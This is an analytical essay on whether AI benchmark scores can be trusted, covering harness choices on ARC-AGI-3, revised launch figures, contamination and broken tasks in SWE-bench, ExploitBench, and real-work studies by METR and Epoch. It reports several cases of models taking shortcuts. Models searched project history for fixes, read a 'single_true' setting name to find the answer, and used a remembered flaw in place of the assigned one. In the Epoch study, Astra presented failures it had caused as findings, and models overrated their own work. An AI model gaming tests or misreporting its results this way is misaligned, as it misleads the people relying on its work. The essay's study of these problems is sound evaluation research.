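The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model keeps only the notes it wrote from one request to the next, not the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter instead uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that the foundation can't read. When the record of the game grows too long, the adapter condenses it, a step known as compaction.

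The foundation tried each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
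| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The Adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and were 3.66 times as fast. Small differences within the table are less reliable, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The standard column, for example, shows Astra scoring twice as high with no reasoning effort as with a little, and it would be odd if that difference were real.

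OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the 99.9% in a table next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two harness settings for Astra "to better match real-world performance", but did not say that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Of the 92 points between the two scores, 55 remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from the changed settings. Under the same harness, Astra still scored eight times as much as Sol, but the launch table implied almost thirteen times.

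Many readers missed the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat.

### When the outside test is too low

OpenAI had made a serious argument for changing the harness five weeks before the launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that Sol's result surprised them, because the same model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet could hardly play these puzzles. They read through its attempts and found two causes in the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time with only a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation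 passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early moves as well.

Bigio and Sanders switched on retained reasoning and compaction, both of which OpenAI uses in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. By their estimate the average human tester scored 48%. (People can fall well short of 100% because the foundation calculates its human baseline only from those who finished a level.)

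The result shows that an independent score can be too low even when the tester is competent and impartial. A customer who used the 7.8% to predict how Sol would handle a long task in Codex would have greatly underestimated the model. A test of dangerous capabilities that impaired a model's memory in this way could make a dangerous model look safe.

The foundation chose a plain harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human ingenuity that went into the software around it. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University that supports this choice. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

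But retained reasoning is a different kind of help from a harness built for one game. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted this in a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but allowed general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

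That seems right, because the two scores serve different purposes. A customer who will use Astra with its memory features wants the Adapter score. Someone comparing Astra with Sol or a rival's model needs scores obtained under the same conditions. TNW objects that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But it concedes that any developer can use the memory features, so the objection matters little for customers who switch them on.

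A harness built for the benchmark can raise scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens on screen and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% and 38.3% without it, although part of the jump from 38.3% comes from a generous scoring rule. The Schema score is strong evidence of what Sol can do with expert help, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer would get.

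The choice of harness can also change which company ranks first. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary list without harness labels, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. The summary list also still shows Sol at 7.8%, so reading it as a record of progress since July would repeat the mistake that followed Astra's launch.

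### Numbers that changed after the launch

On the afternoon of September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its Astra post, withdrew it, and republished it with different numbers. Forlini, reporting for Fortune, compared archived copies of the post. Several figures changed more than once, and OpenAI later restored their original values.

| Figure (%) | First version | That evening | September 4 | Later version |
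|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 87.8 |

Astra's score on a coding test rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. Before the launch, a draft for journalists listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, but the live post listed it as 99.99%.

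Critics saw an attempt to make Astra look better. Anka Reuel, a co-author of the Stanford guide to validity, and her colleague Mike Hardy told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so helps its marketing. The industry calls this "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the system card gave almost no details of the hallucination test, including how many questions it had. OpenAI gave inconsistent explanations for withdrawing the post. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it.

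OpenAI said scores on most tests vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it corrected the numbers to give its best estimate for the models people can use, and that the 11.5% for Sol came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised either, since these settings are usually still changing in the last days before a launch.

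There is some evidence for the innocent explanation. The FrontierMath scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, on which 36 correct answers give 87.8% and 32 give 78.0%. If so, Fable 5.1's ten-point fall was a difference of four problems. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 98.6% and 99.9% are ARC Prize's own results for Astra at "max" and "high" effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the result at the top setting with the best result. That would match a note in the post that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

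Some edits also went against OpenAI. Raising Sol's hacking score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and the changes to the health scores helped a competitor. The same launch table gives Astra 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Still, on the afternoon when most people first read the post, it put Astra's hallucination rate at less than a quarter of Sol's, compared with about a third in both the first and final versions. Two runs can differ because of noise, but the archived copies can't show whether someone chose which runs to report based on their results.

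Chen wants a rule requiring companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a benchmark figure. This is a modest demand. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to their system card. The list even included a correction to the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one test.

### What favorable settings are worth

A developer can raise a score considerably, without making a false statement, by choosing how to count successes. The biggest gains come from allowing several attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, a task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of counting as solved at pass@16, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

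Extra attempts usually raise a score by less than they would if every task were equally hard, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it however often it tries. OpenAI published both single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% within four. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. OpenAI put the single-attempt figure in its main table, which is the more cautious choice.

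Pass@k is a fair measure when it is easy to tell a success from a failure. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, so fifteen failures waste only time and money. Pass@k is a poor guide to how well a model will draft a contract, because a person would have to read all sixteen drafts to find the good one.

Majority voting works differently, because the model has to give a single final answer. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. On a question that it gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%. Voting therefore raises a total score only if the model is more often right than wrong on most of the questions where its answers vary.

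Developers can also gain by reporting the best of several complete runs, as in the earlier example of ten model versions. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, or about 2.9 points too high when the standard error is 2.5 points. That is more than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard. Reporting the highest score from any effort level has a similar effect when several levels perform about equally well. It made little difference for Astra, since the six Adapter runs average 98.3% and the best is only 1.6 points higher.

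Keeping the better result for each task inflates a score much more than keeping the best complete run. Schema's result relied on this kind of selection. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting for Sol, and kept the higher of the two scores, a rule they disclosed. For example, a model that is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each game has a true average of 80. On average, half the games score 60 and are rerun, and half of those then score 100. This raises the reported average to 90, although the model has not improved.

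None of these choices is visible in the headline number, so readers depend on the developer to disclose them.

### Claims that nobody outside can check

Developers often disclose too little for anyone to check a claim. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. This was directly possible for 21%, or about 13 claims. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat it. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with so few claims, the true share could plausibly be between about 11% and 32%.

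Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, used a larger sample of 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford's project for testing models under common conditions. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% had no substantiation, and the other 42% or so fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The higher overall figure is probably partly due to the HELM reports, which exist to document tests in a standard way. "Well supported" may also be an easier standard to meet than "directly verifiable", so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

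The unsupported claims may still be true, and neither audit found that they were false. The audits show how much readers have to take on trust, most of all about safety.

Simula reached a similar view of one of the most detailed documents in the industry, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its researchers, who reviewed the card but didn't test the models, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, very large computing budgets or configurations that it doesn't offer to customers. The review also criticizes a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notice to the user. An outsider whose test triggered the safeguard would have measured a lower score and had no way of knowing why.

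A table of benchmark scores can be hard to reproduce even when it has careful footnotes. In its Astra post, OpenAI used Claude scores from the official leaderboard for one computer-use test instead of Anthropic's own figures, because Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. But for a test of computer-aided design, it used Claude scores that reflect three modifications by Anthropic. For the health benchmark, it tested the Claude models itself, used one of its own models as the grader, and let Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI disclosed all these choices and each is defensible, but a reader checking the table would have to follow a different procedure for almost every row.

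Most groups that might check these scores can't afford to. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 at list prices, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's own testing policy. Averaging five runs for each score would show how much of the variation in the table is due to chance, but it would cost about $1.8 million for one model on one benchmark.

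## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

An accurately reported score can still be a poor measure of the ability a benchmark is named after. The model may have seen the answers in training, or some tasks may be impossible as written. The program that grades the work may reject good answers or accept bad ones, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the task. Even a sound benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the maximum. Coding benchmarks have had all of these problems, and OpenAI has audited two of these benchmarks in detail.

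### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard evidence of coding ability in launch posts. Each task describes a real fault in one of 12 public Python projects, which the model has to repair. Programmers had already repaired each fault, and the model can't see the tests that grade its work. Some of those tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, while others check that the rest of the project still works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500.

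SWE-bench Verified is named after software engineering, but its tasks cover a small part of that job. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. They concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium bugs in Python projects, a much narrower claim than most launch posts implied.

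OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests required details that were not in the task description. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

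That percentage amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could not legitimately pass any of them, its highest possible legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and it had risen only six points in six months. The benchmark was therefore close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between models. A reader who assumed a maximum of 100% would have seen much more room for progress.

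Testers can detect this kind of saturation by examining the tasks that strong models keep failing, but this finds only the faults that lower scores. When a task accepts bad answers, models appear to succeed at it, so nobody reviews it. The result also depends on who reviews the tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks that five leading systems all failed, judged 14 of them faulty, and estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

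### How testers detect contamination

Contamination pushes scores up, and OpenAI first noticed it because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, which must have come from its training. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

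To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorized. GPT-5 was given each task and its solution, then had 15 turns to prompt another model for them. A third model rated how much detail the tested model reproduced, and in the worst cases a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. The tested models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix after GPT-5 had given it only the task's ID.

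Reciting a solution proves that the model was trained on it, but doesn't show how many points the model gained as a result, and OpenAI gave no estimate. A model can also benefit from an example that it can't reproduce word for word, so failing to recite a solution proves little.

Another method is to compare scores on tasks that a model is more and less likely to have seen. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found that models did better on the problems in two older coding benchmarks that were most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because common types of problem also tend to be easier. The cleanest comparison is between old tasks and equally hard ones written after the model's training data ended.

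### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. According to Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts rewrote the problem descriptions and added lists of requirements, and an average solution changes 107 lines of code in four files. When OpenAI questioned models, it had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete solution. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

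In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the procedure. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed:

- AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
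- Five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, with tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements. Other descriptions were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs passed.

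The true number of broken tasks could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers may have called some sound tasks broken. OpenAI doesn't mention giving them any unflagged tasks to measure how often this happened. The company also had a reason to dislike this benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

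### How a model can pass a broken task

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must get at least 10.3 percentage points of its score from broken ones. The two reviews give a range around that figure.

| | Agents and researcher | OpenAI's estimate | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | about 219 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | about 512 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 | 587 |
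| Fewest broken tasks passed | 56 | about 75 | 105 |
| The same, in points | 7.7 | 10.3 | 14.4 |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, 17.3 points of its score came from broken tasks, so it passed more than half of those.

Weak tests can explain some of these passes, because they let incorrect solutions through. The agents considered weak tests the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, another 3.6 points (by the agents' count) or 5 points (by the engineers') must have come from tasks with other main faults. A model can pass some of those honestly. An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but accepts others, and a model that follows the conventions of the surrounding code may happen to choose the name or spacing that the test expects. The model may also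 have remembered the solution or looked it up.

The 10.3 points therefore don't prove that the model cheated or that its training data included the answers. They don't even prove that 80.3% is too high, because the same faults also make correct solutions fail.

Datacurve, whose DeepSWE benchmark competes with SWE-Bench Pro, measured how often each benchmark's tests accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks per benchmark and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

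If SWE-Bench Pro's rates held for every model and task, a model that truly solves a share p of the tasks would score 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p). A perfect model would score 76%, but a real model has scored 80.3%, so the rates can't hold everywhere. Thirty tasks may be too few to represent 731, the judge may have made mistakes, or the best models may pass the strict tests more often than the quality of their code would explain.

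A programming benchmark that lets models look up existing fixes measures searching as well as programming, even though using such a fix is reasonable in ordinary engineering. Programmers keep a record of every change to a project, and in some test setups the record on the test machine included the later repair. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that models searched this history for the solution or looked for the repaired code online. The center collected transcripts of this behavior, then hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. It warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions.

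Shortcuts can be much less obvious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models worked out that only one was right from the name of a setting on the test machine, which included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and retired the test.

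### Old and new versions of ExploitBench

When OpenAI launched Astra, it took the unusual step of comparing the model's scores on old and new tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but 39.0% on a new version built from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, which were disclosed after its training data ended. Contamination could explain the 61-point difference, but the two tests also differ in other ways that could affect the scores.

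The original *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of the flaw and the official fix, and has to build an attack. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). Its grader is much harder to fool than an ordinary set of software tests. To check whether a model can read protected memory, for example, the grader hides a new random number there and requires the model to return it.

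| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41 | 20, all of high severity |
| Target | V8 | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| What earns credit | Each of 16 steps; code execution earns all 16 | Code execution only |
| Is 100% attainable? | Yes | Possibly not |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

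Partial credit raises weaker models' scores considerably. A model that reaches the faulty code and triggers the flaw in every way the grader checks completes five steps and earns 31%, even without a working attack. When Lee and Brumley gave GPT-5.5 no extra help, it triggered 27 of the 41 flaws but never achieved code execution. Sol's 78.5% and 5.5% are therefore not comparable. But partial credit can't explain Astra's drop, because a model scores 100% on the old version only if it achieves code execution on all 41 flaws.

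The scoring of repeated attempts may explain more of the difference. On the old version, OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and counted a success if any of them worked. On the new version, it reports a rate of code execution. Astra's 39.0% can't be the share of the 20 flaws it exploited at least once, because that share would have to be a multiple of 5%. It is probably an average over many attempts. All three scores on the new version correspond to whole numbers of successes in 200 attempts (78, 11 and 23). If a success in any of five independent attempts counted, as in pass@5, a 39% success rate could become as much as 92% (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92), though the gain would be smaller if some flaws were much harder than others.

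The new tasks are probably harder as well. They include official releases of Chrome, whereas the old version does not test a full browser. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution under the test's rules.

There is still direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI says that the 100% may be inflated, and describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and broke in through that. The benchmark gave it full credit, which was also a grading weakness. Another hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, guards against this by having an AI judge confirm that the attack used the intended flaw. But during the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have remembered.

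So contamination raised the old score by an unknown amount, which the 61-point gap does not measure. OpenAI could estimate it better by scoring both sets the same way, with the same number of attempts on the same kind of target, and by asking experts to rate how hard the flaws are. Even then, OpenAI could not use the old version to tell whether Astra's successor is better, because Astra already scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

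### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

The more serious defense of benchmarks is that a flawed test can still put models in the right order; few researchers defend the scores as exact measurements. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the subject, regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In his academic work, he argues that the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of models.

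The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, by repeating the original procedure with new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen, the lead author of the Stanford validity guide, later built a collection of images designed to differ from ImageNet's. They trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

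Datacurve's error rates show why this can happen. Under the formula above, two models that truly solve 60% and 80% of the tasks would score 49% and 62.5%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.5, but the better model still ranks higher. The ranking stays correct as long as the grader's error rates are the same for every model.

The comparison of Astra with Sol fits this argument. Astra beat Sol on both versions of ExploitBench and on the three other hacking benchmarks in OpenAI's launch table. One of those, SRE-Bench, uses privately written programs that neither model should have seen. Astra is very probably the better hacker, however much contamination affected the scores.

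Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because the errors can favor one company's models. A talk at the 2026 World's Fair of AI Engineer, an industry conference, reported how often models tried to recover a solution from a project's history: 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. These figures count attempts, and the talk did not report how many succeeded. Still, a benchmark that leaves the history open could inflate Claude models' scores more than GPT models' scores.

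Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, during this dispute, because some models had copied solutions in this way. After it substituted DeepSWE, OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The harness also matters here, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. When CAIS ran both models in the same harness, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro by 56.7% to 50.5%, but GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4% in the companies' own figures.

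Two tests can also rank models differently when nobody has found a serious fault in either. Both benchmarks below appear under "Coding" in OpenAI's launch table for Astra.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% |
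| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% |

DeepSWE asks for changes to existing projects, and Terminal-Bench asks for work at a computer's command line. Their rankings of the same six models have a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash is second on one and last on the other, and Fable 5.1 is the reverse. Chance may account for some of the order on DeepSWE, where less than seven points separate the models. It can't account for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which matches Astra on one test and scores a third as much on the other. The model may be good at one kind of work and bad at the other. In that case both rankings are right, and which model is best at coding depends on the task.

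In 2025 Hardt and two colleagues found that different benchmarks often ranked language models differently, but that the rankings agreed much better once every model had received the same training for each test. This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. The image-recognition studies largely avoided this problem because their models had learned from the same pictures. AI companies choose their own training data and keep it secret, and outsiders usually can't retrain the companies' models to make their preparation equal.

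A correct ranking of models would also leave many capability claims unsupported. The ranking can help a customer choose between two products, but a claim that a model does the work of an engineer, or has crossed a capability threshold, depends on how good the model is, not on which rivals it beats.

### Better tests and an audit trail

New benchmarks avoid some of the old mistakes. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original, and the task writers never submitted the solutions to the public projects. Its hand-written checks test what the software does instead of how the model wrote it. Such benchmarks are expensive to make and can quickly stop being useful. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three components for the current version of the index, which no longer includes DeepSWE.

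Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a rule for all benchmarks. Anyone who publishes scores would have to report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the publisher did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on a coding test called Expert-SWE but did not say what the test contained or who had checked it.

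One drawback of the proposal is that a detailed list of hidden requirements would help models pass the test if it ended up in their training data. A publisher could avoid most of that harm by releasing only a label for each task, such as "sound" or "tests too strict", and withholding the details until the benchmark is retired.

Even those labels would be a great improvement. OpenAI published its totals for both audits but, as Ganhotra points out, not its label for each task. By the engineers' count, the model that passed 587 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro could have passed anywhere from 338 to all 482 of the sound ones, so its score on those alone could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. With the labels and a list of the tasks the model passed, anyone could work out the exact score in minutes.

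## How much of a benchmark score carries over to real work?

Even with an accurate score on well-designed tasks, a customer can't be sure how well a model will do real work. A benchmark gives the model a clear assignment and grades the result by fixed rules, while most jobs come with vaguer instructions and more demanding judges. Several groups have therefore had people judge models' output by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the models did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested. But in fields where a computer can check the answer, models have achieved things that few people would have predicted from their scores.

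### Code that passed the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR published the most direct comparison so far. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes were attempts at 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks by five models dating from 2024 to September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would accept ("merge") each change and, if not, why. METR did not tell them who had written the changes.

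Maintainers also disagree with each other about human code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best attainable result and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

The acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the score from the benchmark's automatic tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged its code on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

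The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The baseline rests on only 47 human-written changes, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests: it didn't fix the problem, it fixed the problem but broke something else, or it worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. They accepted hardly more code from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, but many more of its failures were only in style. Sonnet 4.5 then improved the style. GPT-5 was much weaker on style than the Claude models. A maintainer can fix an awkward name in a minute, but a change that passes every test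 without solving the problem may do damage before anyone notices.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Because most of the tasks are short, METR is not confident in the exact figures, but it is confident that the difference is large.

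These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR also made approval easier by asking the maintainers to waive their usual requirement for tests. The study covers only one benchmark, one harness and no model newer than Sonnet 4.5, so it provides little evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

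### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, drawn from its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the background that a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

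Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

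A new round followed in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. In research, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so having a model check its own work may be unreliable.

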